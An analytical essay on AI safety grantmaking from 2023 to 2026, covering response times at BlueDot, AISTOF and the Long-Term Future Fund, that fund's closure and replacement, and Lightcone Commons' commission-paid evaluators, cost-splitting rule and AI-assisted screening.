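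According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, the programme has so far awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, or about $3,200 each. The form takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes five days on average. If the mean is five days, at most one applicant in ten can have waited 50 days or longer, a limit that a median would not give. A 50-day wait would have been slightly shorter than average at the LTFF. However, BlueDot doesn't say which applications the average covers, and leaving out undecided ones would lower it.

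The LTFF gave much larger grants, so BlueDot's other programmes make a fairer comparison. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* and BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* give these figures:

| Programme | Size | Stated decision time | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | $4.3M in 1,362 grants |
| Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | $5.3M in 84 grants |
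| Media Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | $0.8M in 11 grants |
| Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | $1.5M in 19 grants |

A graduate seeking $40,000 would apply for a Career Transition Grant and could expect an answer in about two weeks, half the LTFF's median response time in 2022 and early 2023.

BlueDot has an advantage over general funds because it has already taught many of its applicants. It tells people that they are more likely to get a Rapid Grant if they have taken or taught one of its courses, or are active in the field. There are more than 20 countries, including China and India, to which it can't send money. Its advice is "If in doubt, apply", and the form takes only 15 minutes, but it doesn't promise rejected applicants a reason.

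### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors and is meant to act quickly on opportunities. JueYan Zhang, an SFF speculation grantor, has run it since September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants. The fund has given $4.6 million to 46 projects through Manifund, an average of $100,000 each. Some of the money has gone out as loans and investments. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* mentions a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch, whose representative was glad to stop "constantly juggling cash-flow".

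Payments like these help explain why Manifund moves more money than its regrantors do. According to an outside estimate from mid-2026, it moved about $6 million through 234 grants in 2025, with roughly one full-time employee working on AI safety grants. So few staff can handle that many grants because regrantors and donors choose the projects.

AISTOF had no application form in early 2025, according to a draft guide by Manifold Markets (2025) that its writers have since marked as out of date. JueYan Zhang contacted projects, or they contacted him. AISTOF's profile gives no response time or feedback policy. In 2026 Manifund recommended both AISTOF and BlueDot's Rapid Grants for their speed, but founders can check this only for BlueDot, using the average response time that BlueDot itself reports.

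## 2023 to 2026: the search for full-time staff and the closing of the Long-Term Future Fund

While other funders were setting up faster programmes, the LTFF tried to fix its own delays by hiring one full-time person. In its October advertisement for a chair, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) said that the median applicant waited 28 days and some waited much longer. The fund saw many advantages in its part-time set-up, but wrote that relying entirely on part-timers made it difficult to plan or move quickly.

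The fund wanted one person, the new chair, to speed up decisions, settle the strategy, raise money, manage the other evaluators and evaluate grants. The managers disagreed about how far to specialise in AI and whether the fund should be willing to antagonise the big AI companies. They also had little contact with donors.

The advertisement describes an imaginary eight-hour working day for the chair, including 40 minutes on an urgent application and an hour of voting on others. The chair also spends 40 minutes of the weekly meeting on controversial grants. A week of such days would include about nine hours of evaluation, roughly what one of the busier part-time managers already gave, so the chair would have added only modestly to the fund's evaluation hours. Applicants would have gained more from having someone at work during the week who could notice that their evaluator was on holiday and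 take over.

The fund offered a chair between $120,000 and $240,000 a year, starting with a three-month trial. It strongly preferred someone full-time but would consider 20 hours a week. Linchuan Zhang guessed that a good chair could add between $500,000 and $5 million of value a year through better decisions and new donations. The low end is about twice the top salary, but Zhang was trying to fill the post, which may have biased his guess. The fund planned to give interviews and paid trial tasks to about 30 people, and had finished evaluating the first batch of applications by 21 November.

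### No full-time chair

The LTFF seems never to have filled the post. Zhang and colleagues' report on the eleven months to March 2024 lists Caleb Parikh as fund chair, while he also ran EA Funds and stood in as chair of the EAIF. In December 2025 a reader, Ryan Carey, asked under the LTFF's old advertisement whether the managers had decided not to hire anyone. Nobody had replied there by August 2026.

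EA Funds doesn't seem to have explained in public why the search failed. Perhaps no candidate was good enough, or the best ones had better offers. The fund was short of money that autumn. Zhang wrote under the advertisement that Effective Ventures, the fund's legal host, could fire the fund's staff, but gave them no money and had no obligation to keep them employed. An experienced candidate might well have preferred a more secure job.

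The structure that the chair was meant to change therefore stayed in place. According to *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025), EA Funds moved eight-figure sums with only two full-time employees, and most of its grantmakers were part-time contractors. It was about to rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which had founded it. The two organisations hoped the merger would bring more full-time grantmakers, along with in-house legal and finance staff. They also warned donors that they might rename any fund whose staff changed a great deal, most likely the LTFF.

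*Building sustainable momentum*, published by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in early 2026, describes the LTFF as in "maintenance mode pending leadership hires". CEA expected to relaunch it with a new name, a revised scope and a full-time chair. CEA's model was the Animal Welfare Fund, another of the EA Funds, which already had a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek. That fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. This is some evidence that a full-time chair can raise money, although it comes from one fund with different donors and doesn't show whether applicants got faster answers.

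### Response times in 2024 and 2025

The LTFF's median response time barely changed in 2023, from 29 days for the sixteen months to April to 28 days in October. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) gives a median of 27 days and a mean of 42 for the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund, in early 2024. For grants the EA Infrastructure Fund had already paid, the median was 57 days and the mean 61.

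Successful applicants to the EAIF therefore waited about twice as long as the typical applicant. It isn't clear how much of the extra month was spent deciding and how much on legal checks and payment. The 57-day figure also excludes grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid, such as $168,000 for a team at Rethink Priorities that was still going through due diligence, so the full wait for approved applicants was probably longer.

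There seems to be no response-time figure for the LTFF in 2025, but its timetable had become less predictable. When the fund returned to rounds that February, *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* said only that the next one would probably come in the following quarter. Applicants who missed the February deadline therefore had no date to plan around, whereas the old rounds had followed a calendar. By March 2026, Hazell was describing the LTFF as evaluating applications on a rolling basis, so it had either changed its system again or never fully adopted the new one.

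The merger added a delay that evaluators could not shorten. calebp and colleagues announced that EA Funds would not process new grants in June or July 2025. Fund managers could keep evaluating applications, but legal checks and payments had to wait until August. A request that arrived on 10 May, one day after the cut-off, would wait at least 83 days for legal checks and payment, even if an evaluator approved it the same day.

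The fund also seems to have made far fewer grants. Carey asked whether it had really granted only $750,000 in 2025, as he had gathered from its website. The website may have been incomplete, and nobody confirmed the figure. If the figure is right, the LTFF granted less in all of 2025 than it was spending each month in mid-2023.

### Why the managers stepped back

Parikh announced the closing in August 2026, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He spoke for himself and said that the other managers might disagree with parts of his explanation. Besides his view that people who do the work judge it better, he gave two reasons for leaving and one for thinking the field could manage without the LTFF.

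Few other funders made AI safety grants when the LTFF began in 2017. By 2026, several ran large programmes for technical research, policy, career changes and field-building, so applicants whom the LTFF kept waiting could apply to more funders than in 2023.

The managers also had other work that they thought would do more good. Parikh gave the example of Oliver Habryka's work on Lightcone Commons. Asya Bergal had given the same explanation for departures in 2023, when managers were leaving one at a time to focus on their main jobs.

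The last reason was the legal and reputational difficulties of making some grants through CEA. Parikh wrote that most LTFF grants caused CEA no difficulty, but that many of the ones he was most excited about did. These grants, which went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to policy and advocacy, took a disproportionate amount of time. He was adjusting which grants he considered to fit what CEA could handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable, and called his objection a matter of preference rather than a problem that the new fund would inherit.

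That last part seems too kind. The new fund belongs to the same charity and plans to make the same kinds of grants, so its staff will face the same checks unless CEA makes them easier, which Parikh understood it was working on. Such friction also affects small grants most. A commenter on a post by lukeprog pointed out that the legal risk and administrative cost of grantmaking rise with the number of grants, whatever their size. Giving away $3 million in grants of $30,000 takes a hundred sets of checks instead of the one needed for a single grant.

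A full-time chair might have kept the LTFF to its deadlines, but couldn't have removed this friction alone. The remaining managers would still have been just as interested in their other projects.

### The remaining money and the pending applications

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left, enough for nearly five years of grants at the rate Carey had inferred for 2025, and its managers were leaving. Three years earlier, in July 2023, it had been putting good grants on hold because it was short of money.

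Parikh and his colleagues decided to spend about $2.8 million, three-quarters of the balance, on existing LTFF applications and similar projects. Most of this would go through the first funding round of Lightcone Commons, where LTFF managers would still make the final decisions about the LTFF's share. The remaining $0.9 million, approximately, would go to the new fund as a seed grant. Parikh argued that the plan was faithful to the donors, who had trusted particular people's judgement, and that it avoided lowering the funding bar just to spend the balance.

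The managers also chose not to pass on the fund's name. Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of the people who had run it, so a new team using the name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million. It paid more than half of them (468, worth $17.5 million) between January 2022 and March 2024, when complaints about delay were at their worst.

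If an applicant had allowed the LTFF to share a pending application with other funders, the managers copied it into Lightcone Commons, and the applicant didn't have to apply again. The managers could also pass it to the new fund, even after deciding against it themselves, and promised to tell the applicant if they passed it on. Applicants who hadn't given permission could still get a grant from the LTFF's remaining money.

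Parikh promised all of these applicants an answer "either way". He gave no date, so those who had been waiting since the spring still couldn't tell a landlord or an employer when they would hear. But many applicants got a second or third chance without filling in another form.

### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) on 11 August 2026 as a replacement for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). One LTFF manager recalled in 2023 that, soon after he started, people were already talking about closing the LTFF in favour of a dedicated programme at a larger organisation.

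TAIF pays for early-stage work by individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with a new project. EA Funds says on its website that grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. The fund expects grants above $300,000 to be rare, and expects to make none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. Anyone can apply at any time.

The launch announcement describes a "new full-time team", but the team then had only one dedicated grantmaker. Lowe Lundin, the head of the fund, had previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds was hiring an associate who would work with him and spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. Loïc Watine, who became director of EA Funds in January 2026, oversees all its funds, and a new operations manager would serve all of them. Parikh stayed on as an adviser.

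If Lundin spends half his time on applications and the associate spends 80%, together they will provide 1.3 full-time equivalents, slightly less than the 1.5 that a manager estimated for the LTFF in 2023. If applications arrive at the 2023 rate, TAIF will have under three hours for each. It should still be more reliable than the LTFF, because its two evaluators work every weekday, can cover for each other and don't have other jobs that take priority. But it will also be more vulnerable to a single resignation.

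TAIF may run out of money before its evaluators run out of time. It started with a seed grant of about $1 million, enough for 29 grants of the LTFF's average size in the year to March 2023. At the LTFF's pace that year, the money would last about six weeks. EA Funds says TAIF could usefully spend several times as much and is asking donors for it. Without more donations, TAIF could evaluate good applications quickly but then have to put them on hold.

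In the launch announcement, EA Funds argues for fast answers much as LTFF applicants had for years. It adds that founding an organisation usually means months of uncertain fundraising, so reliable early money should lead more people to try. Its example is a first grant of $25,000, which can decide whether a pilot project happens.

Even so, EA Funds declined to name a response time, writing that it wouldn't publish numbers "before we can stand behind them". It warned that answers would be slower in the first few months. Withholding numbers seems wise after the broken eight-week promise of 2023. But the new fund could have told applicants in September 2026 when to send a reminder, or published its waits each month, without promising a speed.

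EA Funds promised to publish the first quarterly report, with response times and other figures, before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by its reports. It doesn't seem to have published one by early December, so there are no figures yet for how many people have applied, how long they have waited or how many have received grants. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* describes TAIF as not yet evaluated.

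### How many grantmakers are there?

By the time the LTFF closed, its shortage of evaluators had become part of a larger argument about who should spend the new money going into AI safety. Julian Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs were included. He called this a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes, but nobody seems to have published a better one.

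Hazell expected these people to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, or $17 million to $33 million each. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving told candidates for his team that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

The money also seemed to be growing faster than the staff. Hazell worked out from old team lists that Coefficient Giving's programme staff on catastrophic risks had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or roughly 26 to 36% a year. If staff kept growing at that rate and funding tripled every year, as one of his readers supposed for the sake of argument, each grantmaker would have to direct about five times as much money after two years.

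A commenter under Muehlhauser's post used similar numbers to question the shortage. With about 50 grantmakers and 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, there were only 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, that is about three grants per grantmaker, many of them simple renewals. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should use everyone who *could* work on AI safety if funded. The commenter was unconvinced, because many people would say that includes nearly all of humanity.

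Averages like these also don't show how unevenly the work falls. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF had about 585 applications for each full-time equivalent, and most of them came from people whom a count of existing workers might leave out.

### What Coefficient Giving means by a shortage

Muehlhauser divided his team's grants into three kinds: incoming proposals, renewals for existing grantees, and new organisations the team helps create. To create one, a grantmaker identifies a gap, finds a founder and helps that person start quickly. This takes far more staff time per dollar than the other two kinds, and he expected new hires to spend most of their time on it. His team had closed an open call for proposals to make room for this work, although he would have liked enough staff to do both.

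Scott Alexander of ACX Grants, who has also evaluated for SFF, didn't understand why money should sit in an account in the meantime. He named five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF gives temporary evaluators a month or two to distribute millions of dollars to groups like these, often on the common-sense judgement that the groups seem good and need money. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this works, and whether SFF should stop if it doesn't.

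Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- it wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving
- its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's funding bar
- it has found new uses for money since its last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months
- it is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant

Only the last two reasons reflect a shortage of evaluators. More staff would not help an organisation that wants a different funder. A reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to each applicant. This seems an easy improvement, since SFF's evaluators could then fund applicants that Coefficient Giving lacked time for but had no objection to.

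Muehlhauser had extended the hiring round's deadline because of "insufficient applications", but a commenter later posted what they described as the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Several readers concluded that the shortage was imaginary, or that Coefficient Giving was too proud to hire ordinary candidates.

The two facts are compatible if few of the 1,500 met the standard. Muehlhauser said that his teams often ended a round with fewer hires than planned because they wouldn't lower their standard, and that managers also had little time to train people. Hazell added that a busy manager would find it harder to check a grantmaker's bad decision than a researcher's paper. Bergal had run into the same problem while chairing the LTFF part-time. So Coefficient Giving mainly lacks people who can supervise others or work without much supervision. But Muehlhauser also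 argued that one missing grantmaker could leave millions of dollars unspent for a year. If so, the standard looks too high, and his critics were right to press him on it.

### What Parikh means

Parikh thought that insight was scarcer than evaluator hours, but he was talking about how to spend billions of dollars. The LTFF's figures support him at that scale. In the eleven months to March 2024, it received 825 applications, and the average grant it paid was about $38,000. Approving every application at that size would have cost $31 million, about 3% of what Muehlhauser expected to direct to AI from one funding partner in 2026. Reading small applications faster can't use up a billion dollars, because people haven't submitted nearly enough good plans.

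At the scale of one small fund, however, evaluators' time was clearly scarce. Suppose a fund receives 100 applications, 20 of them excellent, and has time to read 60 properly. If it can't tell in advance which are excellent, it will find about 12 of them. With enough extra hours it would find the other eight. After that, more evaluators would find no more, and the fund would need better applications. Parikh agrees that extra hours can help, since he says that dedicated staff help a great deal with small grants.

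Muehlhauser doesn't really contradict the second half. He wants people who can decide what is missing and find someone to build it, and he expects them to spend relatively little time on the application queue. He also thinks founders are scarce, but that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. EA Funds agrees that the field lacks organisations and the founders to start them, but argues that an open application form brings in projects that no funder would have thought to ask for.

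The main disagreement is over whether full-time grantmakers are good at deciding which organisations should exist. Parikh doubts it, because they spend so little time doing the work themselves. Muehlhauser says his team has had "strong success" so far, often with founders from outside its own network. One commenter, who had found most attempts to build up the field very hard, wanted much more evidence before joining. Another named several organisations that funders had helped to create, but still saw a "total lack of clarity" about how well the approach works.

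Coefficient Giving could answer part of this by publishing the results of the organisations it helped to start, including the failures, alongside those of new organisations that simply applied. Until it does, the case for hiring is clearest for reading the proposals that have already arrived, which both sides say gets too few hours.

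## 2026: evaluators paid by commission and screening with AI

In July 2026, a month before the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced it was closing, LTFF manager Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share applications, evaluators and costs. Most of the platform's evaluators have other jobs, as the LTFF's did, but they earn a percentage of the money they direct.

Donors pay 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators and 3% to Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. Large donors pay less. At the full rates, a $20 million round would bring the evaluators $400,000 and Lightcone $600,000, so the platform doesn't need a separate donor to cover its running costs. Lightspeed Grants had failed to find such a donor.

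### A round every three months

Habryka wrote in his launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, that people could apply at any time and that those who applied by 23 August would get a decision around 23 October. More rounds would follow every three months, each with a deadline two months before its decisions.

On that calendar, someone who applied on 23 August would wait 61 days, and someone who applied a day later would wait 152 days, until 23 January 2027. People who apply at random times would wait about 107 days on average. The LTFF's old calendar of three rounds a year implied a shorter average wait, 84 days, because the LTFF decided within a month of each deadline.

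A commenter complained that a wait of two to five months was slower than at other major grantmakers. Lightcone replied that only the first round needed to close so early, and that the average wait would then fall to about two months. With a round every three months, that is possible only if applications close about two weeks before decisions, which contradicts the two-month deadline in the launch post. By November, the answers to applicants' questions on Lightcone Commons' *Apply* no longer included a deadline, so new applicants had less information for planning than those in the first round.

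Lightcone also hopes to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, and to cut the average wait to two or three weeks. Evaluators would then have to decide within about a week of each deadline, and either work three times as many hours a year or do each round in about eight hours instead of 25.

People who can't wait for a round may get a direct grant, which a single grantor can approve, as with SFF's speculation grants. Suppose our machine learning graduate asks for $40,000 and a grantor gives her $10,000 the following week. If she is awarded the full $40,000 in the next round, she receives the remaining $30,000 and the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. If she is awarded nothing, the $10,000 comes out of the grantor's budget, although Habryka encourages funders to repay part of it when an application narrowly misses funding.

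Few direct grants were available in the first round. The aim for later rounds is for most successful applicants to get at least some money within one to two weeks of applying. For the graduate, $10,000 would pay for six weeks of research, a little under half the average wait. Unlike at SFF, applicants don't need one of these early grants to be sure of a place in the round.

### Two funders and two projects

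Everyone who directs money on the platform enters a funding order, a list of what they would fund first, up to what amount, and what they would fund next. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

Suppose Ann has $200,000 to give and Ben has $100,000. Both think Alpha is the best project and Beta the next best, but they disagree about how much each should get:

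| | Alpha | Beta | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann would fund up to | $150,000 | $60,000 | |
| Ben would fund up to | $90,000 | $100,000 | |
| Ann pays | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Ben pays | $30,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| The project receives | $150,000 | $100,000 | |

Ann and Ben both want Alpha to get at least $90,000, so they split that amount two to one, with Ann paying $60,000 and Ben $30,000. Ann pays the next $60,000 alone because only she thinks Alpha should get it. They split the first $60,000 of Beta's grant the same way, with Ann paying $40,000 and Ben $20,000, and Ben pays the last $40,000.

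If the two funders had not coordinated, Alpha would have received $240,000, far more than either thought it should get, and Beta only $60,000. With the split, Beta gets $100,000 and the funders have $50,000 left for whatever comes next on their lists. Habryka therefore advises evaluators to make their lists considerably longer than their budgets seem to require.

The rule also makes it easy for funders to join or leave. If Ben drops out, the software recalculates, and Ann pays the whole $150,000 for Alpha and has $50,000 left for Beta.

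A funder can take some advantage of the rule. If Ann put only half her money through the platform, she and Ben would count as equals, and her share of Alpha's first $90,000 would fall from $60,000 to $45,000. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in the first round, admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did.

Funders who don't want to judge projects can rank evaluators instead. Ann might give her first $100,000 to whatever one evaluator recommends and divide the rest between that evaluator's recommendations and another's. When several funders choose the same evaluator, they share the cost by the same rule. Habryka recommends about 10 hours of reading for a funder who doesn't yet know the evaluators, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly.

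A round ends only when every funder has approved the final list, and if one funder changes a budget, the others may change theirs. Lightspeed's approvals came late largely because Habryka was waiting for one busy donor. The Commons had at least eight prospective funders for its first round, and any of them could cause the same delay, though Habryka can remove a funder if the budgets keep changing without agreement. After the round closes, funders have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars any who miss the deadline from all later rounds.

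### What evaluators earn

Habryka asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation, to get to know the applicants and explain their own views to funders, plus 20 to 30 hours per round. Over three months, 25 hours is about two hours a week, less than the three to ten that LTFF managers usually worked. But evaluators can do the work in one or two busy weeks, as LTFF managers did when the fund had rounds.

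The pay depends on how much money funders route through each evaluator. The hourly figures below assume 70 hours for a first round (45 of preparation and 25 of evaluation) and 25 hours for a later one:

| Money directed in a round | Pay at 2% | Per hour, first round | Per hour, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $20,000 | about $290 | $800 |
| $5 million | $100,000 | about $1,430 | $4,000 |

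These rates are upper limits, because Habryka expects many evaluators to work much longer than the minimum, but they are still very high for charity work. EA Funds paid about $60 an hour in 2023, and an evaluator on the Commons would earn the same rate in a later round by directing $75,000. Lightspeed paid its evaluators a fixed $20,000 each, or 1% of the money it distributed.

Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* predicts that evaluators' pay won't quite match industry salaries but will be better than almost anything else in the nonprofit world. An evaluator who directed $1.5 million in each of four rounds would earn $120,000 a year for perhaps 145 hours of work. That is the bottom of the range the LTFF offered for its full-time chair. Asya Bergal had struggled to persuade good people to take a second job reading applications, but recruiting should be easier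 at this rate than at $60 an hour.

However, it may not free up much more of a busy person's time. In July, Mowshowitz planned to publish the 2026 edition of his annual guide to nonprofits soon. In December, he had not had time to renew the guide, so *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz and Balsa Research, 2026) gave readers an update focused on the Commons instead.

### What a commission rewards

An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 researchers who each need $40,000. Small grants take far more work per dollar, so the commission indirectly favours large ones.

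An evaluator earns $800 on a $40,000 grant. In 2023 the LTFF had a little over three hours for each application and funded roughly one in five. At that rate, an evaluator would spend about 15 hours reading applications for each grant and earn about $53 an hour, slightly less than EA Funds paid. On a $1 million grant, the evaluator earns $20,000. Even if each large application took ten hours and only one in five succeeded, that would be $400 an hour. An evaluator who wanted to earn more per hour would therefore recommend a few large grants to established organisations rather than small grants to graduates.

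The evaluators may not think this way. Habryka writes that many of the most effective grants are small, and a funder who agrees can choose evaluators who look for them. But the LTFF existed mainly to make small grants, for which the Commons pays evaluators least. Funders could correct this with a sliding commission. At 5% on the first $50,000 of each grant and 1% on the rest, a $40,000 grant would earn the evaluator $2,000 and a $1 million grant would earn $12,000.

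Evaluators paid by commission also earn more if they keep spending. An evaluator who has $1 million but thinks only $600,000 of it would go to good projects loses $8,000 by stopping there. Funders can look at the bottom of her list and take their money elsewhere if it seems weak, so the danger is greater when they are too busy to check. The commission also doesn't depend on how the projects turn out, so an evaluator whose grants failed would lose money only if funders found out and trusted her less in later rounds.

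Because funders decide who directs the money, evaluators also have a reason to please them. Mowshowitz worried that the platform could damage his and other evaluators' "epistemic environment", meaning roughly that people would stop being honest with them and they would stop thinking clearly. He was less worried because four rounds at SFF had not done this to him. He tries to remember that people trust him with this work because he spends his time understanding things rather than maximising the money he directs.

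Several evaluators also run or help organisations that need donations. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Mowshowitz helps to raise money for Balsa Research, a policy group that was seeking $650,000 in December. Habryka runs the platform, evaluates grants on it and personally picks every evaluator except those brought in by funders. Funders on the Commons are better placed to notice such conflicts than LTFF donors were, because by default they can see every evaluator's funding order. Applicants can see an evaluator's order only if the evaluator publishes it.

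### Who reads an application

The application form has only four required sections, on the project, the use of the money, the people and the logistics, and applicants can keep editing it after they submit. Individuals can apply without finding a charity to receive the money, which makes the Commons more accessible than SFF to someone like our graduate. But Lightcone thinks it probably can't pay people in India or Russia. One reader in India suggested that Lightcone pay for research as a service instead of making a charitable grant, and Lightcone promised to look into it.

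Evaluators on the Commons don't have to read every application, whereas SFF expects each of its evaluators to skim all of them and assigns every application to at least one person for a closer look. In SFF's 2026 round, Mowshowitz had over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours, which left under nine minutes for each even if he did nothing else. He worked longer, in some rounds several times longer, and still felt "starved for time". He thought the process was clearly breaking down, partly because evaluators had to return to every application several times to little purpose. On the Commons, he planned to skip projects outside his main areas of interest.

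This uses specialists' hours sensibly, but some applicants may have no specialist reader. Lightcone's screening team reads every application when it arrives, and several staff members rate it from one to five stars. If 500 people apply, and each of seven evaluators reads the 50 highest-rated applications and 20 others in their own field, at least 310 applications will have no reader outside the screening team.

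One commenter asked whether the screeners would only check that applications were clear and complete, or would act as "pre-evaluators" whose own criteria influenced which projects got funded. The ratings will probably have a large influence on funding, since a busy evaluator will start with the five-star applications. To get funded, a strange but excellent project would need a sympathetic screener or an evaluator who happened to look for it. Lightcone could check whether screeners are giving good projects low ratings by sending evaluators a few low-rated applications with the stars hidden.

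### One application, many funders

Applicants used to fill in a separate form for each funder, and the Commons removes much of that work. Its team copied in recent applications from the LTFF, the regranting site Manifund and the database grantmaking.ai, then emailed the applicants so they could edit the copies. Someone who applies through the Epistemics Fund, which the research organisation Ought sponsors, also enters the Commons round automatically, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. Evaluators can also recommend people who haven't applied anywhere.

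An applicant therefore reaches several funders at once, but the funders' decisions may not be independent. Evaluators see the same star ratings and, by default, one another's funding orders. In future rounds they will also see comments about applicants that earlier evaluators chose to share widely. A mistaken criticism could follow a researcher from round to round, and she might never learn of it or be able to correct it.

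Applicants also lose some privacy. By default, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor can see an application, and any of them may show it to outside referees or reveal publicly that someone applied. Lightcone Commons advises applicants to leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it.

Lightcone doesn't promise rejected applicants a reason. Evaluators are "strongly encouraged, but not required" to explain their choices, and they write these explanations for funders and each other, so applicants can't see them. Sharing them could take very little time, though evaluators might then write less frankly. A safer option would be to tell applicants how many evaluators had opened their application, so that they could at least tell whether they were rejected on merit or because too few evaluators had read it.

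### The first round

Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His list of likely funders in July added up to about $24 million:

| Funder | Expected amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5 million together |
| LTFF | about $2 million |
| ARM Fund | about $2 million |
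| Two smaller donors | about $0.3 million together |

These were intentions, and any funder could still withdraw, so the total may differ from what the round paid out. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for more than 60% of the total, though Tallinn's condition gave the other funders a reason to take part.

By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided and published a report on what it had funded. The decisions were due around 23 October, so they came at most about three weeks late. That is respectable for a new platform with this many funders, and at worst similar to Lightspeed's delay. Successful applicants could expect their money within a month, but funders had two months to send it, so someone approved on 23 October could still be waiting in mid-December even if every funder followed the rules.

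### AI at SFF and on the Commons

Someone who helped to run SFF's 2026 round commented under the launch post that the round used AI in roughly five to ten ways. One tool suggested improvements to evaluators' notes, using a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful notes from earlier rounds. An evaluator had apparently told Habryka that SFF now made people follow a rubric. The commenter said the checklist was only meant as a suggestion, but could see how someone might have taken it for a requirement. People still decided what each project was worth and wrote the notes.

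Mowshowitz, an experienced user, found that the AI tools helped a lot and that improvements made during the round brought big gains. He thought many easy gains remained. However, he gave no figure for the time saved, and in the same post he described the process as breaking down. The number of applications had grown faster than the tools could compensate for.

Much better AI tools wouldn't necessarily get applicants faster answers. SFF's 2026 calendar left more than four months between the main round's deadline and its decisions, and evaluators were supposed to work less than one full week in that time. Even if AI had done all of that work instantly, most of the wait would have remained unless SFF had also changed its calendar.

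On the Commons, people screen the applications. Each application has subject tags and a score from Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Evaluators get AI tools that Lightcone built and a generous budget for using language models, but they can work however they like. They rank the projects themselves, and funders approve the final amounts.

Lightcone doesn't tell evaluators how to interpret a high Pangram score. The score might mean that someone produced the proposal in two minutes, or only that a good researcher with weak English had help with the writing. Detectors also make mistakes. If one wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and 500 people submitted such texts, five of them would get a misleading label that they couldn't see. Evaluators who read the proposal before looking at the score are less likely to hold a high score against the applicant.

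### grantmaking.ai

AI plays a smaller role at grantmaking.ai than the name suggests. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database of people and organisations in AI safety that need money. The team fills in basic profiles from public sources, and the people and organisations can then take over their profiles and add details, such as how many months of funding they have left. Human reviewers publish their favourite projects with explanations, so that a new donor can quickly find some that several trusted people recommend.

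To test the site, Brooks and Manifund planned a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000, with decisions in weeks. That would pay for 20 to 200 grants, many of them the size of an ordinary LTFF grant. If the round went well, the team hoped to distribute about $1 million a month. Brooks wanted AI to sort applications, find relevant background and warn when an organisation was running out of money, but expected this to become possible only over the next year or two. He thought the obstacle was the lack of well-organised data, not the models' ability.

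The site could also help with the shortage of evaluators. Anyone can publish reviews there, and people who review well may earn budgets of their own. A chair in Bergal's position could read 30 of a candidate's old reviews before deciding how much to trust the candidate's summaries.

Brooks promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, so rejected applicants might see what reviewers thought, which neither SFF nor the Commons offers. But when a reader asked about the risks, Brooks replied that public criticism could harm people and that the team hadn't decided how to handle it. One possibility was to show negative comments only to verified funders, but then rejected applicants still wouldn't see why they were turned down.

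Neither SFF nor Lightcone seems to have published data on how much time its AI tools save or how many mistakes they cause. Outsiders could use public records to test this at grantmaking.ai by asking a model to rank a past round's applications without seeing the decisions, then counting how many of the projects that reviewers chose landed in the bottom half. If the number was close to zero, a fund could let the model decide which applications people read first. Otherwise, the missed projects would show what kind of applicant the model overlooks.
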